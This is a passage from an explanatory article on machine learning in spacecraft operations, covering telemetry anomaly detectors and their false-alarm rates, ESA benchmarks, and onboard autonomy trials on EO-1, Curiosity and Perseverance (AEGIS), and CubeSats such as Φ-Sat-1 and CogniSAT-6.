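The top line measures how far the mean and standard deviation would fall if the errors above the threshold were removed. The bottom line penalises a threshold that flags many errors (n) or many separate stretches (m). In effect, the software looked for a few errors that stood well apart from the rest.

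A further step, called pruning, removed weak alarms. The software ranked the flagged stretches by their largest error and looked for a clear drop from each one to the next. In the paper's example, which requires a drop of at least 10%, the two flagged peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest error below the threshold is 0.00994. The second peak is 23% lower than the first, so the first stays an anomaly. The largest error below the threshold is only 7% lower than the second peak, so the software drops the second peak.

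The system detected 84 of the 105 anomalies from SMAP and Curiosity, a recall of 80.0%. It also raised 12 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that were real, was 87.5%. Without pruning, it would have detected five more anomalies and raised 81 more false alarms. It detected 90.3% of the point anomalies and 69.0%, or about 30, of the contextual anomalies, which fixed limits tend to miss. Recall was lower for Curiosity (69.4%) than for SMAP (85.5%) because the rover's activities vary more from day to day.

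From October 2017, SMAP's engineers also piloted the system in operations on more than 700 channels, with retraining every three days. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms kept it from becoming a central part of their work. Hundman and colleagues had warned that the precision in their experiment was too optimistic, because they had tested each channel for only five days around a known anomaly and left out all channels without anomalies.

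### Harder benchmarks

As the JPL data became a standard test for later methods, its short test periods became a more serious problem. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) repeat four criticisms that the computer scientists Wu and Keogh had made of popular benchmarks: many of the anomalies are so obvious that a trivial rule finds them; anomalies are far more common than in real life; some labels are wrong; and anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, so a program can score well by favouring late alarms. At least the first two apply to the JPL data, in which most anomalies were point anomalies and every test period contained an anomaly.

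ESA's benchmark uses continuous records from two anonymous missions, each with over 700 million data points. The first has 118 anomalies in 14 years and the second has 31 in three and a half years. That is eight or nine a year for each, although ESA has altered the timelines to hide the missions' identities. Engineers also labelled "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets, which look unusual but need no response. The second mission has 613 of these, about 20 for every anomaly.

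Kotowski and colleagues tested an adapted version of Hundman's forecasting software and some simpler methods. One of the simpler methods flags any value more than five standard deviations from the channel's mean, so it is little more than a fixed limit set automatically.

| Test | Forecasting network with pruning: precision / recall | Five-standard-deviation rule: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
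| Mission 1, 6 channels | 99.9% / 42.4% | 28.8% / 16.9% |
| Mission 1, all 58 monitored channels | 5.0% / 87.0% | 0.2% / 76.1% |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | 97.8% / 54.0% | 6.1% / 100% |
| Mission 2, all 47 monitored channels | 5.8% / 96.4% | 20.3% / 97.2% |

The benchmark's precision includes a correction, so it is only roughly the share of alarms that were real, but the network's precision still fell sharply when it monitored all the channels. Each extra channel adds a chance of a false alarm, and because the channels are connected, one disturbance can set off alarms on many of them. On the full second mission, the simple rule did better than the network, which could not forecast that mission's many commanded events. On the 11-channel test, another simple method, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, reached 95.1% precision and 94.0% recall.

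The scoring used in the table is also lenient for every method, because it counts an alarm for a rare nominal event as correct, while an engineer would probably count it as a false alarm. When Kotowski and colleagues scored only real anomalies, no method accurately detected the nine in the second mission's test data.

Work in 2026 improved on these first results. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) combines methods tailored to the first mission. The pipeline placed near the top of an ESA competition on that mission, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform on others. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that chooses a method to suit each mission's statistics. The system needs no labelled faults, can start in a mission's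 second month, and matches or beats methods that train on labels. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods with and without labels on the same data, and *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) studies detectors for small processors, a step towards running them on board. All four papers use the same ESA data, so good results do not establish that a method works on a new spacecraft, whose faults nobody has labelled yet.

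### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

Low precision is hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a detector examines a million short windows of telemetry a month, 10 of which contain real anomalies. If it catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the normal windows, it will raise about 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of less than 1%.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
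- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Engineers would see about 33 false alarms a day and a real one every three or four days. If each false alarm took 10 minutes to dismiss, the false alarms would take up about 167 hours a month, or one person's full working time.

Catching more anomalies would barely help, since perfect detection would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 110, to about nine per million normal windows. Software can merge neighbouring alarms, which helps because false alarms often come in bursts. It can also wait for two flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. This would leave about one false alarm a month if false alarms were independent, but the noise or manoeuvre that causes one usually lasts into the next window, so more would remain. Waiting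 would also miss any fault that lasts only one window.

The example is not especially harsh. The SMAP pilot processed over a million telemetry values a day, and ESA's two missions had about nine anomalies a year, compared with 10 a month in the example.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms that are usually false. In the example, an engineer who carefully investigated 100 alarms would have about a 40% chance of finding nothing real. Checking the next 100 less carefully would be reasonable, but it would make the detector less effective. If engineers properly investigated only half the alarms, a 90% detection rate would in effect fall to 45%. Hundman and colleagues observed that investigating even a couple of false alarms could discourage SMAP's engineers. This is the developers' impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the calculation above.

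In response, they set a minimum score for any channel that raised too many alarms, based on its past scores or on engineers' feedback. This reduces the number of alarms, but the detector will also miss a real fault whose score falls below the minimum. Frequent retraining carries a similar risk, because a network that trains on the latest data every three days could come to treat a slowly worsening fault as normal.

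### ESA's roadmap for mission operations

In 2021, ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt drew up a roadmap for using AI in mission control, with 14 planned uses. It did so mainly because it aimed to operate twice as many missions by 2030, according to De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap*. By 2025, ESA and its contractors had developed tools for nine of the 14 uses. A planning tool for the XMM-Newton space telescope had cut the time spent on repetitive tasks by a factor of three to seven, and more than half of the centre's missions had adopted an assistant for searching operational documents.

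The roadmap's original plan was to improve the centre's data systems while building each tool. This did not work once ESA tried to extend the tools to more missions, each with its own peculiarities, so the agency made data management a central part of the plan.

ESA's tool for monitoring spacecraft health was in use as a beta product in 2025, in Darmstadt and at the German space operations centre. It is less ambitious than the detectors in the benchmarks. Policella and colleagues explain that first-time anomalies are the exception in daily work, so the team concentrated on those engineers already knew. An engineer builds a "signature" from events that should or should not occur together. For example, the software can report that a unit has changed its configuration without being commanded to. Learned components help match patterns in the telemetry and suggest related channels. This design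 largely avoids false alarms because a person has described each pattern in advance, but it cannot be expected to find new kinds of fault.

### Sorting science data

Scientists use similar methods to sort the observations that spacecraft send home. *Integrating Machine Learning for Planetary Science* (Azari, Biersteker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of TESS, a NASA telescope that produces about a million new light curves, or records of a star's brightness, each month. A small, regular dip in a light curve may mean that a planet is passing in front of the star. Mars rover teams may have only five hours to study new data before choosing the next commands, and a classifier can rank the most unusual images first.

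Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg measured how well such sorting can work in *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (2018). They trained a neural network on signals from the Kepler telescope that people had already labelled. On test data, it ranked a likely planet above a false signal 98.8% of the time, and it helped them find two new planets. Errors are much less serious here than in spacecraft monitoring, where a fault that nobody notices in time may destroy the spacecraft. If the network ranks a real planet too low, the light curve stays in the archive and someone can still find the planet years later.

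### Is an adviser really harmless?

The case for starting on the ground depends on bad advice from the software leaving a mission no worse off than before. For a missed fault, this holds as long as engineers keep doing everything they did without the software. But ESA wants these tools partly to run more missions with less work. If engineers look at fewer plots because the detector has raised no alarm, they may miss a fault they would once have found. The old limit checks would still run, but they are weakest on contextual anomalies, which the detector was added to find.

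False alarms can also do harm by drawing attention away from real ones. An engineer dismissing 33 alarms a day has less time for the older alarms, even if those have not changed.

The opposite problem is over-reliance, in which people accept advice without checking it. It matters more for software that explains a fault than for software that only flags one. ESA's assistant for ground-station engineers uses a language model to answer questions about an incident from past reports, emails and chats. A second model checks whether the retrieved documents support each answer, and engineers can see the sources. In 2025 the assistant's developers were still working to reduce invented statements. Showing the sources helps only if engineers open them, and they will probably do so less often after a long run of correct answers. If the assistant then identifies a healthy component as faulty, an engineer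 could switch it off. The software would have affected the equipment without sending a command. The same is true when a person approves a plan that a model has drafted, as with the rover drives that JPL later planned with a language model.

How critical a detector is therefore depends on how people use it. The same detector could fit NASA's software Class D during a quiet cruise but not during an emergency, when decisions become critical to the mission.

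### What a ground detector has to prove

A detector is useful if it gives warning early enough to act on. The 14 hours of warning before the gyroscope failed would have been enough to shut it down. However, developers usually measure warning time on old data, where they already know that a fault is coming and can read any earlier rise in the detector's score as a warning. Kotowski and colleagues found that the forecasting software tended to raise alarms before the labelled start of an anomaly, partly because smoothing spreads the errors out in time. Some apparent early warnings may therefore come from the smoothing.

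The alarm rate must also be low enough for engineers to investigate every alarm. This rate is the easiest thing to measure. At the rate in the earlier example, one month of live data would contain about 1,000 false alarms, enough for a good estimate.

It is much harder to show that a detector finds new faults that existing alarms miss. The best test is shadow mode, in which engineers fix the settings in advance, run the detector on live data, and later compare its alarms with the faults that occurred and the existing alarms. Policella and colleagues planned to judge their clock predictions this way until engineers trusted them. On old data, those predictions had come about a week in advance on average and included a problem that the engineers had not noticed at the time.

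A spacecraft with nine or ten anomalies a year provides very few cases. If a detector caught nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. A year in shadow mode could show that a detector raises too many false alarms, but not that it is reliable. Pooling data from several missions would help, although Kotowski and colleagues found large differences between just two. ESA is funding KP Labs and Airbus to develop methods for verifying machine learning, with telemetry anomaly detection as one of three test cases.

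In 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory began a two-year trial of software from the start-up PiLogic on the power system of a working CubeSat experiment launched in 2022, according to SpaceNews' *PiLogic partners with Air Force lab to test satellite fault-prediction software*. The software combines engineering models with probabilities to find the most likely cause of a problem, much as Remote Agent's diagnosis program did. PiLogic's chief executive, Johannes Waldstein, argues that conventional machine learning suits fields with a lot of data "where you can afford to be wrong", and that many space applications have too little data to train it.

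## Testing autonomy in extended missions, 2003 to 2019

JPL tested several of its next autonomous programs on spacecraft in extended missions, when operators have less to lose. Hobbs and colleagues explain that testing autonomy in orbit is expensive and mistakes can be serious, which discourages organisations from launching a prototype just to test it. An extended mission removes much of the expense because the spacecraft is already in place. Operators also have years of telemetry showing how it behaves, and they can usually replace its software by radio.

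Old spacecraft also have drawbacks. Their processors were slow even at launch, some of their hardware has worn out, and their budgets leave little for testing. The risk is not always small, because a craft in its extended mission may still be doing valuable science and nobody can replace it quickly.

### Replanning on Earth Observing-1

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land. The satellite's primary mission lasted a year, and its extended mission began in January 2002. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, describe the Autonomous Sciencecraft software that JPL then added. It let the satellite choose new targets based on its own pictures:

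1. Scientists send a list of targets, such as the volcano Etna.
2. A planner called CASPER schedules the pictures, along with the turns, instrument settings and radio contacts they require.
3. The satellite photographs a target in 220 bands of visible and infrared light.
4. Onboard classifiers examine up to 12 of those bands for clouds, lava, floods or ice.
5. If they find something new, CASPER schedules another picture on a later pass. If the picture is cloudy or nothing has changed, the software can discard it and choose another target.

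CASPER revised an existing plan, whereas Remote Agent had produced each plan as a batch. When a new request arrived, CASPER added it to the plan and looked for conflicts, such as two activities that together needed more power than the satellite had. It then moved, added or deleted an activity and checked again until no conflicts remained. A second program turned the finished plan into commands.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment's software could use about 4 million instructions per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million for a desktop computer at the time. A week of observations contained about 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken 224 MB of memory, but CASPER, the planning software, had only 32 MB, so it planned the week in outline and filled in details only for the near future. It still took about eight minutes to plan each observation, according to *Operational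 Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005).

The team gave the software control in steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The software detects clouds in images on board |
| May 2003 | It sends test commands to the satellite |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out plans that CASPER made on the ground |
| October 2003 | The software takes a calibration image and sends it to Earth |
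| January–February 2004 | It takes science images, given only the targets and a few settings |
| April 2004 | It analyses images and orders follow-up observations |

The July 2003 step resembles shadow mode, in that engineers could inspect CASPER's plans before any of them took effect.

The software ran on the data recorder's processor, which was separate from the one that controlled the satellite. Several layers of checks also protected EO-1. To keep an instrument from overheating, for example, operators checked that every command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off. CASPER planned the two commands together, the second program monitored how long the instrument had been on, and the original fault protection could still shut the instrument down. These layers were not all independent, because JPL generated many of the second program's checks automatically from CASPER's model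 of the satellite. A mistake in that model could have passed through both programs.

Sherwood and colleagues report that the second program originally had many more checks, which slowed it so much that instruments turned on late and stayed on too long. The team had to simplify the program.

### The learned classifier

Most of the first classifiers on EO-1 were not learned. Experts wrote rules that compared the brightness of a pixel in different bands with fixed thresholds. The main exception was a classifier for ice and snow, which Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2005) describe in *Learning Classifiers for Science Event Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*. It was a linear support vector machine, which gives each pixel a score for each of five classes (land, cloud, snow, water and ice):

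s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + b

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are the pixel's brightness values in 11 bands. Training sets the weights w₁ to w₁₁ and the constant b separately for each class, and the classifier assigns the pixel to the class with the best score. The classifier consisted of 60 learned numbers. A more flexible version would have compared each pixel with up to thousands of training examples, which was too slow for EO-1.

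The team trained the classifier on 50 images that an expert had labelled and tested it on 50 others, with 91 million pixels in total. It classified 81.3% of the pixels correctly, while an expert's hand-written rules classified 82.9% correctly. If pixels that either method left unclassified count as water, the classifier's accuracy is 83.8% and that of the rules is 83.0%. JPL sent both classifiers to the satellite.

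| Class | Share of test pixels | Hand-written rules: precision / recall | Learned classifier: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 59% | 93.7% / 95.7% | 95.3% / 95.2% |
| Cloud | 17% | 77.2% / 55.1% | 83.3% / 65.7% |
| Snow | 14% | 71.4% / 84.3% | 78.5% / 77.4% |
| Water | 8% | 81.0% / 91.0% | 63.6% / 66.1% |
| Ice | 2% | 53.3% / 49.7% | 39.9% / 47.8% |

Land makes up most of the test, so the overall scores are a poor measure of accuracy on ice. The learned classifier missed more than half of the ice pixels, and most of the pixels it labeled as ice were something else. It was also worse than the hand-written rules on water, partly because water is dark and often produced invalid readings, which the learned classifier could not handle.

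The classifier's mistakes mattered less than they appear to, because the satellite's software compared proportions between pictures, such as the share of a lake's pixels that were ice, rather than single pixels. It could not compare two pictures pixel by pixel because an uncertainty of one second in the timing of a picture shifted it by about 7 km, or 230 pixels. If the classifier made similar mistakes in both pictures, they partly cancelled out.

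The main advantage of learning was saving work. The expert had studied 175 spectra and repeatedly corrected the rules until they had 20 steps, whereas the learning algorithm needed only labelled images. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports that EO-1 used support vector machines for over a dozen years.

### The reported savings

According to Sherwood and colleagues, EO-1's mission manager estimated that the annual labour cost of ground operations fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million. That 60% cut was the most hoped for in the 1995 study behind Doyle's plan. In Space.com's *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, Steve Chien of JPL said that mission costs had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year. The two estimates presumably cover different costs. Chien thought the savings had probably led NASA to extend the mission to October 2007.

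Part of the $1.5 million saving came from automating the ground system, not from the onboard software, and Sherwood and colleagues do not subtract the cost of developing the software. They put the total benefit over five years at $115.5 million, but $108 million of this is a notional value for extra science. They priced EO-1's images at $1,000 each, or $2.4 million a year, and assumed that the software made the results ten times as valuable. Their evidence was that the satellite had sent home 837 MB of selected data instead of 97,350 MB, a 116-fold reduction. This saves radio time, but it produces more science only if scientists lose no data they need and have a good use for the time saved.

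The software became EO-1's normal planning system and remained so until the mission ended in 2017. NASA reports that from 2004 it took over 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands. The planning system, part of which ran on the ground, controlled everything except orbit changes. One of the larger improvements was to the ground part, where a better model of the instrument's temperature let EO-1 take 33% more images.

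### How AEGIS chooses a rock

AEGIS solves a problem that rovers face after a drive. The rover has time and power left, but scientists have not yet seen its new surroundings and cannot tell it where to point a narrow-view instrument. JPL first sent AEGIS to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, when the rover was nearly six years into a mission planned for 90 Martian days. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, explain how it picks a target:

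1. The rover takes a wide picture with its navigation camera.
2. AEGIS finds sharp changes in brightness and links them into lines. It splits the lines where they bend sharply and joins fragments whose ends are close together.
3. It fills in the background, which leaves closed outlines. Most of these are rocks.
4. It measures each outline's size, brightness, shape and position, and rejects any that fall outside limits set by the scientists.
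5. It scores the rest, and the rover photographs the winner in detail.

The score on Opportunity was

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two measured properties, α₁ and α₂ are +1 or −1 depending on whether scientists want high or low values, and β, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the second property. Suppose scientists want large, dark rocks and set β to 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, one rock has a size of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.6, so it scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A slightly smaller rock, with a size of 0.7 and a brightness of 0.2, scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and wins.

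None of this is learned. The closest step to training was when engineers adjusted some settings using 246 pictures from Mars, then fixed those settings for flight. AEGIS came out of a larger JPL project that used machine learning to rank data, but the machine learning part did not fly with AEGIS.

Opportunity's infrared spectrometer no longer worked, so AEGIS could direct only the camera. The team did not have the money or time to produce a new version of the rover's flight software, so it wrote AEGIS as a separate module and started it with an existing command meant for detecting dust devils. It also cut the memory AEGIS needed from 64 MB to 4 MB. The team still ran 348 tests of individual functions, held three code reviews and tried the software on a full-size rover in a sandbox.

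The first 16 runs on Mars had mixed results. Ten found mainly rocks, although a driving fault prevented the detailed picture in two of these. Two correctly found no targets in pictures of bare soil, and one reached its time limit. The other three picked out mostly or only things that were not rocks, including the rover's own tracks, cables on its deck and specks near the horizon. The team then changed the settings to avoid picking out the cables and specks.

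### From a camera to a laser

When AEGIS chose a bad target on Opportunity, the rover wasted a picture. On Curiosity, AEGIS controls ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock and reads its composition from the light of the resulting plasma. A bad choice there could damage the rover with the laser or ChemCam's telescope with sunlight. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes checks that exclude any target on or too near the rover, or too close to the direction of the Sun.

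Curiosity was also in an extended mission when JPL installed AEGIS in October 2015. The team first let AEGIS process images and choose targets, then gradually let it act on its choices, until it could point ChemCam and fire the laser. These trials took until February 2016 because they had to fit around the rover's study of a dune field. Scientists began using AEGIS routinely in May.

AEGIS can also correct the aim set by people on Earth. The rover's pointing is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 mm at 3 m, so it can miss mineral veins, some of which are less than 5 mm wide. AEGIS takes a close-up, finds the vein and adjusts the aim. Francis and Estlin report that these corrections improved the pointing in every run up to March 2018.

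The original paper, *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), reports the often-quoted success rate of over 93% across 2.5 km of driving, compared with about 24% for blind targeting. In blind targeting, the rover fired the laser at a preset angle, and about half the shots hit soil, according to NASA JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*.

The first-year success rate of 93% rests on a small sample. Yirka (2017), in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*, reports 54 uses of AEGIS in 11 months. If 51 of the 54 had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 99%. Over four years, the rate was lower but still above 86%, compared with less than 20% for blind targeting, according to NASA JPL. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, wrongly applies the 93% to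 all four years.

ChemCam also collected more data. Yirka reports a rise from 256 to 327 laser measurements a day, or 28%. NASA JPL's later figures are 255 and 311, a rise of 22%. Both sources compare one period with another, so differences in terrain or in the scientists' plans may explain part of the change.

JPL added AEGIS to Perseverance in May 2022, during the rover's primary mission. Francis and Estlin attribute that decision to the software's success on Curiosity, and it is the clearest case in this period of software moving from an old spacecraft to a new one. In one campaign of 83 Martian days, the Perseverance team used AEGIS in 45 of 48 plans. By 11 May 2026, it had chosen 293 targets on Perseverance and 596 on Curiosity. Scientists have also found new uses for it. In spring 2026, when Curiosity's data arrived late and planners did not know exactly where the rover was, they scheduled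 two AEGIS observations (Schwenzer 2026, *Mars Curiosity Blog Sols 4852-4858*).

### ASTERIA and the limits of a small satellite

ASTERIA was a CubeSat telescope that JPL and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to show that a very small satellite could point steadily enough to study planets around other stars. It began its 90-day primary mission in November 2017, and JPL later used it as a test bed for autonomy. Two of the programs JPL developed for it, neither of which used machine learning, would have let the satellite manage its own activities and work out its own orbit.

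The first replaced timed commands with a task network, in which each task lists the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. Taking a picture, for example, might require a steady camera, a visible target and free storage. If the preceding turn ran late, a list of timed commands would still start the exposure at 10:05, while a task network would wait until the turn was complete, or drop the picture if the target was no longer visible.

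The second program was meant to find the satellite's orbit without GPS. The satellite photographs an object whose position is known, such as another satellite, and measures its direction against the background stars. One picture narrows the satellite's position to a line. Several pictures, combined with the equations of orbital motion, determine the orbit. The position error across the line is roughly the distance to the object multiplied by the angular error in radians. An error of 10 arcseconds is about 50 m for an object 1,000 km away, but over 7,000 km for an asteroid 150 million km away.

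JPL lost contact with ASTERIA in December 2019 and continued the work on the ground, so the satellite provides little evidence of how either program would perform over months in orbit.

### What a trial has to prove

A new program must first avoid interfering with the spacecraft's other software. On EO-1, a separate processor made this easier. AEGIS shares the rover's main processor, so its engineers limited its memory and ran it as part of a task that could not delay urgent work. According to NASA JPL, no action by AEGIS on Perseverance has triggered the rover's safety protections. If its 293 targets are treated as independent trials with equal risk, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such events is about 1% per target.

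The program must also stop safely. The Opportunity run that reached its time limit ended without harming the rover, which is direct evidence that AEGIS can do so. But AEGIS checks the clock itself, so it could miss its deadline if it got stuck between checks, much as Remote Agent got stuck waiting for a signal. Opportunity had a further safeguard because its computer shut down several times a day, which removed AEGIS from memory.

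Finally, the program has to do better than people on the ground could have done in the same time. For AEGIS, the comparison is with blind targeting, because scientists have not seen the new site. A geologist with the pictures in hand would probably do much better than AEGIS, but the mission does not have that option. A stronger test would choose at random between AEGIS and blind targeting after each drive, although few scientists would want to give up good measurements for it.

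### Only survivors reach an extended mission

Spacecraft that fail early never become test beds. Three Corner Sat, a small-satellite mission that carried the CASPER planner, lasted only a few hours after its launch in December 2004 because the rocket malfunctioned. Almost all of CASPER's flight record comes from its years on EO-1, a healthy satellite with an experienced team.

Testing autonomy only on spacecraft that survive to an extended mission can make the software look safer than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 new spacecraft are healthy and 20 have faulty sensors, and that an autonomous program fails on 1% of the healthy craft and 20% of the faulty ones. On all 100, it would fail 4.8% of the time. If all the healthy craft but only four of the faulty ones survive to an extended mission, a trial on the survivors would show a failure rate of 1.9%, understating the risk to a new spacecraft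 by a factor of about 2.5.

Age can also bias the result the other way, because worn parts may cause failures that a new craft would not have. Nobody can tell from a few missions which effect is larger. Engineers can partly correct for the missing failures by simulating the faults that ended other missions, much as the Remote Agent team used false readings to simulate faults.

Landing and entering orbit cannot be tested in an extended mission, because the spacecraft has already done them by then. EO-1's planner never controlled orbit changes and AEGIS does not drive the rover, so their long records are of little use in judging autonomy for flight control. The only machine-learned component in regular use was a classifier that helped decide what to photograph.

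## Machine learning on low-budget satellites, 2013 to 2026

Cheap satellites let engineers test learned software in orbit without waiting for an expensive spacecraft to finish its main mission. A CubeSat can share a rocket with dozens of others, and a team can often build a replacement within a couple of years. If an experimental program has a 2% chance of destroying its spacecraft, the expected loss is $20 million on a $1 billion science craft and $20,000 on a $1 million CubeSat. The $20,000 is probably less than the cost of more testing. Low-budget missions can also use commercial chips that run neural networks much faster than the radiation-hardened processors on most science craft.

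These satellites first used machine learning in their payloads. In December 2013, JPL and its partners launched IPEX, a 10 cm CubeSat that carried the CASPER planner from EO-1 and a classifier trained to label parts of a picture, for example as cloud. If a classifier like this mislabels a picture, the mission loses some data but the satellite keeps working. The errors are also easy to count, because a person can check the labels against the picture. Classifying pictures on board was useful because Earth-observing satellites take more pictures than they can transmit, and many show mostly cloud.

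### How Φ-Sat-1 discarded cloudy pictures

ESA's Φ-Sat-1 launched on 2 September 2020 to test a neural network for this job. It was one of two roughly shoebox-sized CubeSats in a mission that measured ice and soil moisture, according to ESA's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*. Its network ran on a Myriad 2, a chip that Intel also sold for smart cameras and a $99 drone. Du (2025) calls this the first use of a deep neural network on a space-qualified AI chip.

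Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues (2020), in *CloudScout*, describe how they built and trained the network before launch:

1. The satellite's camera was new and had taken no pictures from orbit, so the team used 21,546 from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. They adjusted the pictures to imitate the new camera and added a noisy copy of each, for a total of 43,092.
2. They kept three of the 13 colour bands, the most that the chip's software could accept.
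3. A company's machine-learning program had already marked the cloudy pixels. The team labelled a picture "cloudy" if the share of these pixels reached a threshold.
4. They trained the whole network with a threshold of 30%, so that it learned what clouds look like. Then they froze the layers that detect shapes and retrained the final layers with a threshold of 70%, the rule for the mission.
5. They converted the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, as the chip required, and tested the network again, because rounding can change its decisions.
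6. On board, the network would turn each picture into a probability of cloud. The satellite would discard the picture if "cloudy" was the likelier label and otherwise keep it for transmission.

ESA's requirements were an accuracy of at least 85%, false discards of at most 1.2% of all pictures, and a file under 5 MB, so that operators could send up a new version by radio. To limit false discards, the team changed the penalty that training tries to reduce:

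L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + 2(1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 for a cloudy picture and 0 for a clear one, ŷᵢ is the network's probability of cloud, and N is the number of pictures. The added factor of 2 doubles the penalty for mistaking a clear picture for a cloudy one. If the network gives a clear picture a 90% probability of cloud, the penalty is 4.6, but if it gives a cloudy picture a 10% probability, the penalty is 2.3. Training therefore pushed the network towards keeping doubtful pictures.

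The finished network was 92% accurate. It took a third of a second per picture and drew 1.8 watts, or about 0.6 joules each time. For every 1,000 pictures, the results were:

| Decision | Cloudy pictures | Clear pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 325 | 10 |
| Send to Earth | 68 | 597 |

The satellite would thus transmit about a third fewer pictures. The false discards were 1% of all pictures, or 1.7% of the clear ones.

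These figures probably overstate the network's accuracy. Giuffrida and colleagues present them in their abstract as test results, but explain later that they ran the network on all 43,092 pictures, including the 74% or more it had trained on. They also tried 24 difficult pictures, and the network got eight wrong. It missed six of the eight cloudy pictures, including one full of fog, and discarded two of the 16 clear ones. Both discarded clear pictures showed ice. The network gave them a 99% and a 96% probability of cloud, so a stricter probability threshold would not have saved them. A scientist who studies ice would therefore lose far more than 1.7% of the useful pictures.

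The team also changed the network before the flight. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes a version that classified each pixel instead of the whole picture, so the 92% figure does not apply directly to the network that flew. After launch, the network first ran in shadow mode, in which the satellite saved every picture along with the network's decision and researchers on the ground compared the two (AIwire, 2020). ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) then announced that the filter worked in orbit, which is a weaker claim than an error rate.

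Once a filter discards pictures, nobody can check its decisions unless the mission sends down a random sample of the rejected ones. At the pre-launch error rates, 1,000 rejected pictures would include about 31 good ones. Operators of the successor, Φsat-2, went further. They had planned to transmit only the results of the onboard programs, but decided to supply less processed data as well because developers would find it useful, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images*.

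### Choosing the next picture

In July 2025, JPL and the Irish company Ubotica tested dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6, a CubeSat launched in March 2024. In dynamic targeting, the satellite checks a scene before photographing it, whereas a filter works on pictures already taken. According to Ubotica, the satellite tilts forward to photograph the ground 500 km ahead, analyses that picture on board, and turns back to point straight down in time to photograph anything worthwhile. A satellite in low orbit covers 500 km of ground in about 70 seconds, so it has to finish the analysis and the turn within that time. EO-1 could also schedule a follow-up picture, but only on a later pass.

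Looking ahead could more than double the number of clear pictures a satellite takes. Suppose two thirds of the scenes below are cloudy and the satellite has room for 100 pictures. About 33 will be clear if it photographs whatever it passes over, compared with about 74 if it looks ahead with a detector as good as the pre-launch Φ-Sat-1 network and has enough scenes to choose from. The July flight showed that the sequence works, but measuring the gain would require many passes with and without the look-ahead step.

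Dynamic targeting also moves learned software closer to controlling the bus, since the label on a picture now influences where the satellite points. The conventional attitude control software still makes the turn, much as it did for Remote Agent, so a wrong label wastes only a picture and a little energy, as long as the attitude software refuses unsafe turns.

CogniSAT-6 has also served as a general test bed. Ubotica's *One Year of CogniSAT-6* reports that the satellite ran more than 20 JPL programs, including detectors for ships, surface water and heat, and received tens of software updates. In November 2026, Ubotica demonstrated onboard software that schedules a satellite's observations of ships (SatNews, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026).

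Some of the publicity exaggerates how new this is. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) covers onboard image analysis, which EO-1 was already doing in 2004. The changes since then are in the range of things a network can recognise, the speed of the analysis and how soon the satellite can act on it.

### OPS-SAT and the limits of an orbiting laboratory

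ESA launched OPS-SAT on 18 December 2019 so that outside teams could test software in orbit that was too risky for ordinary missions. The CubeSat had a powerful computer for experiments and a simpler one that kept the satellite running. If an experiment crashed, operators could switch off the experimental computer and start again.

One of the early experiments came from IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute. Feresin (2021) describes a neural network that found clouds in pictures of 4 million pixels. It ran on a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, which suits the repetitive arithmetic of a neural network. ESA first ran the network on a picture on 22 March 2021. OPS-SAT's own operators built SmartCam, which labelled the satellite's pictures so they could choose which to download. *Deploying artificial intelligence capabilities by hybridizing a neural network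 on a satellite* (2023) lists SmartCam among the successful uses of AI in spacecraft.

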